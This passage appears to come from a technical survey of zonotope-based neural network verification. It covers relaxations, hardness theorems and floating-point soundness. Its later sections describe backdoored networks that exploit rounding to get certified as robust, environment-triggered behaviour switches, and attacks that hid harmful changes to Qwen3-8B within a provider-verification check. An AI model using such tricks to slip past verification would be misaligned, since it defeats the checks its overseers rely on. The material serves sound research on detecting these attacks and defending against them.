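Neural networks used in control are usually small, and the zonotope has to pass through them many times. EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026) lists CORA among four tools compared that year on 12 benchmarks with neural networks in control systems. Wu and colleagues use zonotopes while the system runs. Their simulated quadrotor carries a hanging load through a gate, and a tanh network compresses its 16 state variables to eight. At each step, the controller passes a zonotope of possible states through this network and checks the worst case. The quadrotor avoided collisions in all five trials, compared with one of five when the controller checked only the most likely state. Five trials are few, and they do not prove that the system is safe. The set calculation is sound for the compressing network, but Wu and colleagues found that their model of how the compressed state evolves is too inaccurate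 to extend the guarantee to the quadrotor.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder for zonotopes than the networks above. Their attention layers multiply uncertain quantities by each other and compute the attention weights with a softmax, which involves exponentials and a division. ReLU networks suit zonotopes because everything outside the activation functions is exact, but in a transformer each of these operations needs its own linear approximation and new noise symbols. PyRAT's developers nevertheless list transformers among the architectures it supports.

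In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026), both of the CORA team, show how far verification has come with language models. They studied small networks that researchers train as readable stand-ins for parts of a language model, and used reachability analysis to bound how much a stand-in can differ from the original when someone replaces words with synonyms. They obtained bounds at every layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. At layer 1, for example, one type of stand-in deviated by less than 1 in each of the 768 coordinates. But verifiers cannot yet handle the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff started afresh at each layer with the convex hull of the values that the perturbed sentences produced there, instead of carrying the input set through the preceding layers. Their bounds hold on that hull, which may leave out values that other points of the original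 input set would produce.

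## Tighter variants of the zonotope and the limits they meet

For inputs in [−1, 1], the network with output y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) has the exact range [0, 2], but the plain zonotope gives [−1, 3]. Some of the excess arises because zonotopes are symmetric, so they must enclose each ReLU in a parallelogram with twice the necessary area. The rest comes from relaxing each neuron separately. Several variants of the zonotope reduce these errors, but all of them make bounds harder to calculate.

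### Constrained zonotopes

A constrained zonotope keeps the affine forms and adds linear inequalities that the noise symbols must satisfy:

{c + Aᵀe : every entry of e lies in [−1, 1], and Be + d ≥ 0}.

Ghorbal and colleagues already used constraints on noise symbols to handle branch conditions in programs. In control theory, Scott and colleagues (2016) used equations as constraints. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) uses inequalities instead, because they suit ReLU. Affine layers change only the affine forms, not the constraints.

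The output y of a ReLU with input x satisfies y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. PyRAT keeps the plain transformer's form for each unstable neuron and adds these two constraints. They cut the parallelogram down to the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). In the example, the hidden neurons have the forms

h₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃
h₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₄,

and the constraints, multiplied by 2, are

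1 + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ ≥ 0
1 − ε₁ − ε₂ + ε₃ ≥ 0
1 + ε₁ − ε₂ + ε₄ ≥ 0
1 − ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₄ ≥ 0.

Half the sum of the first and third expressions is y = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄, so y can't be negative. The range is now [0, 3], with the upper bound still at 3 because ε₁ = ε₃ = ε₄ = 1 and ε₂ = 0 satisfy all four constraints.

In a plain zonotope, an analyzer finds a range by adding up absolute values. With constraints, each bound is a linear program over all the symbols and constraints. Lemesle and colleagues note that solvers struggle as networks grow and that their results are often unsound with respect to real arithmetic. PyRAT uses a bound that needs no solver. To bound a form v = v₀ + Σⱼ vⱼεⱼ from below, it subtracts nonnegative multiples λₖ of the constraint expressions. Each expression is at least 0, so subtracting it can only lower the value. The analyzer then ignores the constraints and takes the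 lower end of what remains:

v ≥ v₀ − Σₖ λₖdₖ − Σⱼ |vⱼ − Σₖ λₖBₖⱼ|.

This holds for every choice of λₖ ≥ 0, and the best choice gives the same bound as the linear program. In the example, setting every λₖ to 0 gives the old lower bound of −1. Setting λ = 1/4 for the first and third constraints subtracts half of y and gives a bound of −0.5. Raising both multipliers to 1/2 subtracts all of y and gives a bound of 0. PyRAT searches for good multipliers by gradient ascent, and it can stop at any time because every intermediate bound is sound.

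### What separate relaxations cannot prove

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of a ReLU over a given range, so no convex relaxation that uses only each neuron's own range can improve on the upper bound of 3. The relaxed network reaches this bound at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where both neurons receive the value 1. The triangle for the range [−2, 2] allows each to output up to 1.5, although the true output is 1. The triangles don't include the constraint that when one neuron receives 2, the other receives 0.

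A constraint that involves both neurons solves this. Since y equals x₁ plus the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, it is at most x₁ + 1, while the two triangles together give only an upper bound of x₁ + 2. In the noise symbols, the new constraint is ε₃ + ε₄ ≤ 0, and with it the range of y is exactly [0, 2]. A constrained zonotope can therefore be exact here, but someone has to find the right constraint. The tightest convex relaxation of k neurons together has to cover up to 2ᵏ linear pieces. MN-BaB, another verifier, relaxes several neurons at once.

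How the network expresses a function also affects the bound. To handle max pooling, the tool DNNV replaces the maximum of two values by

max(a, b) = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b) − max(0, −b).

The last two terms add up to b, but if b lies in [−1, 1] and the verifier relaxes them separately, the result can differ from b by up to 0.5 in either direction. The constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x don't reduce this error. PyRAT avoids the problem by using max(0, a − b) + b. This version isn't exact either. For a and b in [0, 1], it gives the maximum an upper bound of 1.5. A more general question is which functions some ReLU network computes in a form that a given relaxation bounds exactly. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) cites Baader and colleagues (2024) and Mao and colleagues (2026) for work on the expressivity of convex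 relaxations.

### Splitting into cases

A verifier can also split the problem into cases instead of improving the relaxation. Fixing the signs of both neurons' inputs gives four cases, in which y equals 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 0. Each case is linear, so it needs no relaxation, and the sign conditions become linear constraints on ε₁ and ε₂. The first three cases have the range [0, 2], so the bound is exact. Splitting only one neuron isn't enough, because if the verifier fixes the first neuron's input as nonnegative, the second neuron can still output 1 under the triangle relaxation at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where its true output is 0, and the upper bound remains 3.

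Splitting the input box also helps, but less in this example. On a square of side w at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, the upper bound is 2 + w/2. Proving y ≤ 2.1 therefore requires squares of side 0.2 or less at that corner, and no finite number of input splits proves y ≤ 2. Splitting on neurons always finishes, because a linear program can decide each case once every sign is fixed, but k unstable neurons can require 2ᵏ cases.

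According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ReLU networks. It first looks for a counterexample with random points and known attacks. It then analyzes the whole problem and splits only the parts it can neither prove nor refute. Tighter bounds therefore leave fewer parts to analyze, but each part takes longer, so the tightest relaxation isn't always the fastest.

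### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope represents all the cases in a single description. It has the usual noise symbols plus binary symbols that can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations connect the two kinds. Bird and colleagues introduced hybrid zonotopes for control systems. Lemesle and colleagues credit Ortiz and colleagues (2023) and Zhang and colleagues with extending them to neural networks.

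A ReLU whose input lies in [−1, 1] shows how this works. With one binary symbol b, let

x = 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂
y = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂
ε₁ − ε₃ = 1 + b
ε₂ + ε₄ = b − 1.

If b = 1, the first equation forces ε₁ = 1 and the second leaves ε₂ free, so x and y both equal 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, which gives the rising part of the graph. If b = −1, the second equation forces ε₂ = −1, so y = 0 and x can be anything in [−1, 0]. A third equation sets x equal to the neuron's actual input. Each neuron therefore needs four ordinary symbols, one binary symbol and three equations, the same counts Lemesle and colleagues give.

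The description grows linearly with the number of neurons, although it represents a union of up to 2ᵏ constrained zonotopes. It captures a ReLU network exactly, and an analyst can build it once and reuse it for different input sets. Bounding the output is harder, because finding the largest value over all combinations of the binary variables is a mixed-integer linear program, which solvers typically handle by searching through cases. Lemesle and colleagues report that the method so far works only on small networks.

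### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope allows products and powers of the noise symbols:

x = c + Σᵢ (α₁^Eᵢ₁ · α₂^Eᵢ₂ · … · αₚ^Eᵢₚ) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼhⱼ.

The αₖ and βⱼ lie in [−1, 1], the exponents are nonnegative integers, and c, the gᵢ and the hⱼ are fixed vectors. The second sum is an ordinary zonotope, which usually represents the approximation errors. The set can be curved and nonconvex. For instance, x = α and y = α² describe an arc of a parabola exactly.

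In the square-root example from the section on affine forms, t = z² − x has the exact range [−0.109, 0], but affine arithmetic gives [−0.139, 0.075] because it treats ε₁² as independent of ε₁. A polynomial zonotope keeps the powers and represents t exactly:

t = (−15 − 44ε₁ − 42ε₁² − 12ε₁³ + ε₁⁴)/1024.

But its range is harder to find. Bounding each term separately, taking even powers to lie between 0 and 1, gives [−0.110, 0.041]. The lower end is almost exact, but the upper end is still too high because the terms can't all reach their maximum at the same ε₁. Multiplication also quickly increases the number of terms, so in practice an analyzer has to limit the degree.

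Activation functions still need a relaxation. If a polynomial zonotope were exactly the graph of a ReLU over [−1, 1], the output y would be 0 for all values of the symbols that make the input x negative. A polynomial that is 0 on an open set is 0 everywhere, so y could never be positive. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that no polynomial zonotope is exactly the graph of a sigmoid either. Every polynomial zonotope can be described by polynomial equations and inequalities, but the sigmoid's graph can't, because it involves an exponential. For such functions, the verifier uses an approximating polynomial and a bound on its error.

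Xie and Alanwar argue that the usual Taylor polynomial, expanded around the middle of the range, works poorly for wide sets. Raising its degree improves accuracy only at points closer to the middle than the function's nearest singularity in the complex plane. The function 1/(1 + 25x²) is smooth on [−1, 1] but has singularities at ±0.2i. With degree 10, its Taylor enclosure is 3 · 10⁷ times wider than the true range, and higher degrees make it worse. A Chebyshev polynomial, chosen for accuracy over the whole interval, gives an enclosure 1.3 times the true width. Sigmoids that switch sharply between two modes of a controller cause the same problem for Taylor polynomials because they have singularities close to the real axis. The choice of polynomial makes no difference for systems whose equations are already polynomials.

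Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) applied polynomial zonotopes to neural networks built as analog circuits. These use little power, but small variations in manufacturing change their weights. The researchers found that two transistor parameters explain most of the variation. They modeled each of the circuit's 64 possible weight values as a cubic polynomial in these two parameters, with a third symbol for the remaining variation. Each layer multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain values. A polynomial zonotope can keep these products and so record that the same parameters affect every layer, whereas a plain zonotope would replace each product's nonlinear part with new symbols.

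They compared the results with 1,000 random circuit simulations. The times are per input. "Verified" means that the network provably classifies an input correctly for all parameter values within one or three standard deviations (σ).

| Network | Simulation | Sets | Samples enclosed | Nominal accuracy | Verified, 1σ | Verified, 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 5,480 s | 9.5 s | 99.1% | 98% | 96% | 27% |
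| Iris | 866 s | 1.2 s | 98.0% | 92% | 88% | 48% |
| MNIST | 29,593 s | 1.8 s | 97.8% | 87% | 78% | 59% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 84,409 s | 3.4 s | 99.5% | 93% | 81% | 28% |

On the MNIST networks, the set computation is thousands of times faster than the simulations, even though it ran on a home computer and they ran on a 32-core workstation. But part of the speedup comes from replacing the transistor-level circuit with a fitted polynomial, which took 12 minutes of simulation to set up. The guarantee also covers only the polynomial, not the circuit, as the samples outside the enclosures show. At 3σ, most of the verified accuracies drop sharply. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues attribute this to the size of the variations, though the percentages alone don't show how much of the drop comes from loose enclosures.

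### Bounding a probability

When a property fails for a few inputs, a user may want to know how likely those inputs are. In 2024, Goubault and Putot combined zonotopes with Dempster–Shafer structures, which assign probabilities to sets instead of single points. The combination suits inputs whose distribution is only partly known.

Suppose that in the two-neuron network we know only that x₂ lies in [−1, 1] and that x₁ lies in [−1, 0] with probability 0.5, in [0, 0.8] with probability 0.4 and in [0.8, 1] with probability 0.1. We can then bound the probability that y ≤ 1.5. On the first interval, the zonotope gives y ≤ 1.34, so the inequality always holds. On the last, the constraints h₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂ and h₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂ give y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ 1.6, so it never holds. On the middle interval, the zonotope proves neither. The probability is therefore between 0.5 and 0.9. If the inputs are independent and uniform,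 the probability is about 0.86. Dividing the inputs more finely narrows the bounds, but if every input needs its own division, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Why exact answers are hard

All the exact methods above can take exponential time. Froese and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can avoid this for all networks, even among networks with only one hidden layer. A similar result follows for deciding whether one zonotope contains another, because that problem is equivalent to one about networks with one hidden layer.

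Consider a network without biases that adds some ReLU neurons and subtracts others:

g(x) = Σᵢ max(0, wᵢ · x) − Σⱼ max(0, vⱼ · x).

The first sum is the farthest that the zonotope Z⁺ reaches in the direction x, where Z⁺ is the sum of the segments from 0 to each wᵢ. The second sum is the farthest that Z⁻ reaches in that direction, where Z⁻ is built the same way from the vectors vⱼ. If Z⁺ lies inside Z⁻, it can't reach farther in any direction, so g is never positive. Otherwise, Z⁺ reaches farther in some direction, and g is positive there. For example, the neurons h₁ and h₂ give the diamond with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). It lies inside the rectangle [0, 2] × [−1, 1], which is the zonotope of 2max(0, x₁) + |x₂|, so h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2max(0, x₁) + |x₂| for all inputs.

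One can decide containment by checking each corner of the inner zonotope. With n generators in d dimensions, this takes time n^(d−1) · poly(N), where N is the number of bits in the input and poly(N) is some polynomial in N. The main theorem on zonotopes is that this is close to optimal:

Deciding whether one zonotope is not contained in another is W[1]-hard with respect to the dimension d. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, no algorithm solves the problem in time ρ(d) · N^{o(d)} for any function ρ, where N is the input size.

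The exponential time hypothesis is the conjecture that no algorithm can decide in time 2^o(n) whether a logical formula with n variables and at most three literals per clause is satisfiable. Here o(d) stands for any function that grows more slowly than d, so the exponent of N has to grow at least in proportion to the dimension. W[1]-hardness means that an algorithm running in time ρ(d) · poly(N), where the exponent of N is fixed, would give a similar algorithm for finding k mutually connected nodes in a graph, with k in place of d, and most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists for that problem.

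The theorem also applies to the functional order from the section on inputs and outputs. Moving ‖P_X u‖₁ to the other side turns its condition into

‖(C_Y − C_X)u‖₁ + ‖P_X u‖₁ ≤ ‖P_Y u‖₁ for every direction u,

which is a containment test for two centered zonotopes, with one dimension per program variable. Checking this order is therefore hard for many variables, whatever the procedure. For few variables, counting corners is much better than Goubault and Putot's search over signs. In the plane, thirty generators give at most 60 corners, compared with about a billion sign combinations.

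For deeper networks, Froese and colleagues count the output layer as one of the ℓ layers. For every fixed ℓ ≥ 2, deciding whether an ℓ-layer ReLU network with d inputs can output a positive value is W[ℓ − 1]-hard with respect to d, and the same lower bound on time holds, even without biases. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on are believed to contain progressively harder problems. The direct method, which goes through every region where the network is affine, takes time n^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N) for layers of at most n neurons, so its exponent is optimal up to a constant factor when ℓ is fixed.

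If the depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input, and no algorithm solves it in time ρ(ℓ) · N^o(ℓ) under the same hypothesis. No algorithm can even approximate a network's maximum over a polyhedron within any fixed factor in time ρ(d) · N^o(d). A fast verifier therefore can't guarantee, for example, that its bound is at most ten times the true maximum on every network.

The proof for one hidden layer encodes a graph problem as a network. The problem is to decide whether a graph whose nodes have k colors contains k mutually connected nodes, one of each color. The network has one input per color. Each node gets a number, and three neurons produce a spike of height 1 when the input for the node's color equals that number. Three more neurons per edge produce a spike when the inputs for its endpoints' colors add up to the sum of the endpoints' numbers. The numbers come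 from a set such as {1, 2, 4, 8, 13}, in which every pair has a different sum, so the sum identifies the edge. If the graph contains k such nodes, some input produces one spike per color and one per pair of colors, and the output reaches k + k(k − 1)/2. Otherwise every input misses at least one of these spikes, and the output is at least 1 lower. Finding the maximum of the network therefore solves the graph problem.

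### What remains possible

The theorems rule out an algorithm that is fast and exact on every network. They do not apply to sound methods that sometimes give no answer, and they do not show how hard a particular network is. For the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, the direct method's bound is on the order of 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹ regions. An actual input box may intersect far fewer, and good bounds can settle many of them together.

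In low dimensions, approximate containment is also easier than exact containment. Froese and colleagues derive from earlier work a polynomial-time method that replaces a centered zonotope Z by a zonotope Z′ with only on the order of d log d/ε² generators, such that

Z′/(1 + ε) ⊆ Z ⊆ (1 + ε)Z′.

The number of generators in Z′ does not depend on how many Z had, so checking the corners of Z′ takes time that depends mainly on d and ε. This lets us estimate by what factor one zonotope must grow to contain another. However, the method is randomized and the inclusions hold only with high probability, so an analyzer that used it to merge noise symbols would need a separate check to stay sound.

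Designers can also choose a network that is easy to verify, as DiffAI did for image classifiers. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses the training loss itself as the proof. A barrier certificate is a function B of a system's state that is positive on all unsafe states, at most 0 on all initial states, and decreasing over time wherever it equals 0, so a system that starts with B ≤ 0 can never reach an unsafe state.

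Earlier methods trained a network B on sample states, ran a verifier, and trained again if the proof failed. Kranzlmüller and colleagues instead pass zonotopes through the network at every training step. If the zonotope for the unsafe states gives B a lower bound of L, the loss term for those states is max(0, −L + ε) for a small ε > 0. For L = −0.2 and ε = 0.01, the term is 0.21, and training adjusts the weights to raise L. The other two conditions have similar terms. Since every zonotope encloses all the true values, a total loss of 0 proves all three conditions.

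Checking the third condition first requires enclosing the states where B = 0. The method does this using the noise symbols that the output shares with the input, much as CORA does to narrow down unsafe inputs. It repeats this step while splitting the state space, which produces a union of small zonotopes that encloses these states.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues report that the method scales well with the number of state variables. It avoids the worst case of the hardness theorems because it needs only one network that the zonotope bounds can handle, and training moves the weights toward one. The loss may never reach 0, though, even if the system is safe.

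## Proofs in real arithmetic and networks that run in floating point

The bounds in the last two sections hold for networks that compute in real arithmetic, but deployed networks round the result of almost every operation. The verifier usually runs in floating point too, so rounding in either the network or the verifier can invalidate a proof. A verifier may account for its own rounding but not the network's.

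Rounding in a zonotope verifier's own arithmetic can make it report a false proof. The verifier finds the lowest value of an affine form by subtracting the sum of the coefficients' absolute values from the constant. Suppose the correct class's score minus another class's score has the constant 1.0001, one coefficient of 1 and 10,000 coefficients of 2^−25. In single precision with rounding to nearest, 1 + 2^−25 rounds to 1. A verifier that starts with the large coefficient therefore gets a total of 1 and a lowest value of about 0.0001, and reports a proof that the correct class always scores higher. The true total is about 1.0003, so the difference can be as low as about −0.0002.

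Now suppose that the verifier uses exact fractions and the network computes

h = max(0, x + 2^24)
y = h − 2^24

for x in [0.25, 0.4]. In real arithmetic y = x, and the verifier correctly proves that y is at least 0.25. In single precision x + 2^24 rounds to 2^24, so the network returns 0 for every input in the range.

FLUCTUAT accounts for rounding both in the program it analyzes and in its own computation, but most network verifiers account for neither. According to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), five of the seven tools ranked in VNN-COMP 2025 (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and nnenum) assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own computation. PyRAT rounds its intervals outward, which accounts for rounding in its own computation but not in the network.

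Talbot warns in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that rounding errors accumulate as a verifier runs and can make its results unsound. Attackers can exploit this. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024) found verifiers that overestimated the radius within which the class could not change, and they found adversarial examples inside the overestimated radius.

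### The rounding error of one neuron

Before its activation function, a neuron with n inputs computes a dot product w · z, which takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions. Each operation multiplies its exact result by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, where u is the unit roundoff. Whatever the order of the additions, each product wᵢzᵢ passes through at most n roundings: its own and those of the sums that contain it. Without overflow or underflow, this gives the classical bound

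|fl(w · z) − w · z| ≤ γₙ Σᵢ |wᵢzᵢ|, where γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image in single precision, γₙ is about 784 · 2^−24, or 4.7 · 10⁻⁵. The error bound is this factor times the sum of the absolute values of the products, not times the result. If the absolute values add up to 10 but the products themselves add up to only 0.01, the error can be as large as 4.7 · 10⁻⁴, almost 5% of the result.

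In double precision, γₙ is only 8.7 · 10⁻¹⁴. In half precision, a 16-bit format with p = 11, it is 0.47, and it rises to 3.5 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. At that value, the bound is useless because it allows errors larger than any value the dot product could have.

The error bound must hold for every order of summation because a network's definition doesn't specify one, and the result of floating-point addition depends on the order. In single precision, (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 is 0, while (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 is 1. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, explain that GPU libraries reorder sums and fuse operations, so the same network can give slightly different results on different hardware, or even in two runs on the same GPU.

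Actual errors are usually much smaller than the bound. Yao and colleagues compared worst-case bounds with measured errors for single operations, such as one matrix multiplication, on four types of GPU. For transformers, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Their system checks whether a remote provider ran the model a customer asked for by testing whether the results are close enough to those of a second computation. It applies worst-case bounds only to one operation at a time because they become too loose over a deep network. Up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B, a language model, still hid a harmful change within those bounds. None succeeded against thresholds based on measured errors, but legitimate rounding errors could exceed those thresholds.

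### How ERAN accounts for rounding

DeepZ and DeepPoly are part of ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab. The lab describes ERAN as sound under floating-point arithmetic, except for the linear and mixed-integer solvers that its RefineZono and RefinePoly analyses use.

DeepZ, by Singh and colleagues, uses interval coefficients and rounds their endpoints outward to cover the verifier's own rounding errors. These coefficients can also represent the network's rounding. If the network rounds a value with affine form v, the result is v(1 + δ) for some δ between −u and u, apart from underflow. Multiplying every coefficient of v by the interval [1 − u, 1 + u] covers all these results.

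GPUPoly, ERAN's version of DeepPoly for GPUs, handles rounding in the analysis separately from rounding in the network. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, by Serre, Müller and colleagues, describes custom linear-algebra functions written partly to keep the analysis sound in floating point. Murray explains from the source code that every interval operation rounds its lower end down and its upper end up, which covers the analysis's own errors. To cover the network's errors, GPUPoly moves each product outward to the next representable number in both directions before adding it. It adds no margin for the network's additions. The outward-rounded bounds already contain their results if the network performs them in the same order and precision as the analysis.

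GPUPoly widens each product by one step of the format it computes in, so a double-precision analysis covers only a double-precision network. To cover a single-precision network, the analysis must also run in single precision.

GPUPoly's developers claim that their bounds hold for any order of addition, and Murray assumes this is true. However, the rule as he describes it does not seem to guarantee this. Suppose a neuron adds 2^24, −2^24 and a thousand 1s, so the exact sum is 1,000. If the network adds the 1s to 2^24 one by one and then subtracts 2^24, it gets 0 in single precision. If the analysis adds the two large terms first, the widening puts their sum in [−3, 3] and the total between about 997 and 1,003, which excludes 0. The classical bound allows an error of about 2,004 here, so it covers 0. An ordinary network is unlikely to have such weights, but an attacker could choose them.

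### A flipped ReLU and a flipped class

A network has a branch at every ReLU, but taking the wrong one cannot make the result jump, as it could at the unstable tests in programs. Suppose a neuron's value before the ReLU is −10⁻⁷ in real arithmetic and 2 · 10⁻⁷ on the machine. The two executions take different branches and return 0 and 2 · 10⁻⁷, so they are closer together after the ReLU than before it. In general,

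|max(0, a) − max(0, b)| ≤ |a − b|.

A ReLU involves no rounding, because it returns either 0 or its argument. An analyst can therefore carry an error bound through it unchanged, without comparing pairs of branches. The same is true of max pooling, because even if the machine picks a different neuron than real arithmetic would, the result's error is at most the largest input error. Sigmoid and tanh are also continuous, but their floating-point versions round, so each adds its own error.

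In the two-neuron network y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) from earlier sections, with inputs in [−1, 1] and single precision, the first two additions each contribute an error of at most 2^−24 and the last at most 2^−23, for a total of about 2.4 · 10⁻⁷. The zonotope analysis proved that y is at most 2.4 whenever x₁ ≥ 0.5. If outputs of 2.5 or more are unsafe, this leaves a margin of 0.1, which is far larger than the rounding error, so the network is also safe in floating point. A proof in real arithmetic that y is at most 2 would not establish the same bound in floating point without a closer analysis of the rounding, because it leaves no margin for error.

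A classifier's last step returns the class with the highest score, and this choice changes abruptly when two scores cross. If the correct class leads by less than the combined rounding error of the two scores, the floating-point network may return another class. A robustness proof for that network therefore has to show that the lead, called the margin, stays above a bound on the rounding error, not just above 0.

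Rounding also makes the network's scores discontinuous. In single precision, the first network in this section, y = max(0, x + 2^24) − 2^24, returns 0 for x = 1 and 2 for the next representable number, 1.00000012.

### Early counterexamples

In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to defeat complete verifiers, which decide exactly whether a network is robust. They searched for images almost exactly ε from the point where the class changes. A verifier correctly proves such an image robust in real arithmetic, but a small rounding error can make the class change within ε.

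The same year, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks with a backdoor that changes the predicted class when the input contains a special pattern. A complete verifier certified these networks as robust because it did not reproduce the rounding that the backdoor relied on.

Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity (2025) used the environment in which the network runs, such as the precision or the order of summation, as the trigger. For example, a neuron that adds 2^24, 1 and −2^24 returns 1 or 0 depending on the order, and later layers can use the difference to switch the network's behavior. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such attacks. They argue that a proof should therefore cover the deployed network with its actual arithmetic, and that this takes much more computation than a proof about an idealized network.

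### Certificates with room to spare

The verifiers that Jia and Rinard attacked leave no safety margin. Most practical verifiers overestimate how much the output can change, and the overestimate might be large enough to absorb the rounding error. Murray tested this on Lipschitz-based certification, which overestimates a great deal. This method computes one constant L for the whole network such that moving the input by a Euclidean distance d, measured over the whole image, changes the margin by at most Ld. An input is then robust within the radius ε if its margin is greater than Lε. For ReLU networks, L comes from multiplying the spectral norms of the weight matrices. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

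Murray attacked a certifier that he had developed with James Tobler and Hira Taqdees Syeda. The certifier has a machine-checked proof of correctness and uses exact fractions, so only rounding in the network could make it wrong. For each of three ordinary networks, he used a known attack to move test images into another class, then searched back along the line for pairs of points that the certifier got wrong. He stopped after 30 counterexamples per network. Their radii were between about 4 · 10⁻⁸ and 2 · 10⁻⁶ in single precision, at most 5 · 10⁻¹⁵ in double precision, and between 4 · 10⁻⁴ and 9 · 10⁻³ in half precision.

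The single-precision radii are far too small to matter for images. Murray therefore also searched at the radii used to evaluate the networks, which were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. He allowed only images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values and found no counterexamples.

He then changed the weights by adding a large constant B to every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusting the output layer to subtract its effect. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and L stays the same because it does not depend on such constants. But single-precision numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the machine loses much of the original signal. The rounding errors in the scores grew by about six orders of magnitude.

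| Network | Radius | B | Refuted certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10⁶ | 24 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 3 · 10⁶ | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 4 · 10⁶ | 370 (7.9%) |

The altered MNIST network classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40% before the change. The certifier declared 9,549 of 10,000 images robust, but for 24 of them Murray found another image within the radius that the network classifies differently when run in floating point. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true number may be higher.

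### Adding the network's rounding to the proof

Increasing L cannot fix this, because the jumps caused by rounding don't shrink as two inputs get closer. Murray keeps the constant for real arithmetic and bounds the rounding separately. Let D be a bound on the distance between the machine's values and the real values after one layer, and let r be a bound on the size of the real values. For a following ReLU layer with weights W and bias b, and without underflow, the new bound is

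D′ = (‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖)D + κ‖|W|‖r + u‖b‖, where κ = γₙ + u(1 + γₙ).

The matrix norms are spectral norms, and |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The first term is the old error, amplified by the layer, and the others are new rounding errors. Rosa's bound for loops has the same structure. The method also checks at each layer that no value can overflow, since the error model would not apply otherwise.

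At the last layer, a similar formula gives a bound E on the error of the margin. The certifier needs this bound twice, because the machine computes the margin at the original input x and also decides the class at the perturbed input. Write m(x) for the margin that the machine computes. The new check is

m(x) − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where E₁ holds at x and E₂ holds at every input within ε of it.

This check rejected every counterexample Murray had found, and it certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual radii. He proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but he ran a separate Python implementation that has no such proof.

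He compared the method with GPUPoly on five networks. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, with 62 classes in one version and 47 in the other. The table gives the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly and the tool proves robust:

| Network | Murray, real | Murray, single | GPUPoly, real | GPUPoly, modified | GPUPoly, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
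| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The last column shows GPUPoly's single-precision mode, which proves almost nothing on four of the five networks. Part of the loss comes from the analysis itself, because its outward rounding in single precision accumulates from layer to layer. To separate this from the loss caused by covering the network's own rounding, Murray modified GPUPoly to analyze in double precision but widen each product by the single-precision unit roundoff. The modified tool still lost most of its proofs on three networks. It also isn't fully sound, because it underestimates the rounding of additions. Correcting this could only reduce the number of proofs.

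In double precision, covering the network's rounding cost neither tool a single proof. In half precision, neither proved anything.

GPUPoly had an easier property to prove in the comparison than Murray's method did. It works with a range for each pixel, so Murray gave it the largest box that fits inside his Euclidean ball. For MNIST, this let each pixel change by only 0.0107. However, all five networks come from a training method that keeps L small, which favors Lipschitz-based certification such as Murray's. The comparison also did not include DeepZ, so it does not show how much a zonotope analysis would lose.

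Murray's method lost more than half of its proofs on CIFAR-10 but few on the other networks. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while the radius determines how much room the original check leaves for them. On CIFAR-10, the bound on the input's size is 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network. The two networks have the same hidden layers, so network size does not explain the difference. Also running the network in double precision and measuring how far the two results differ raised the CIFAR-10 figure from 16.96% to 27.52%.

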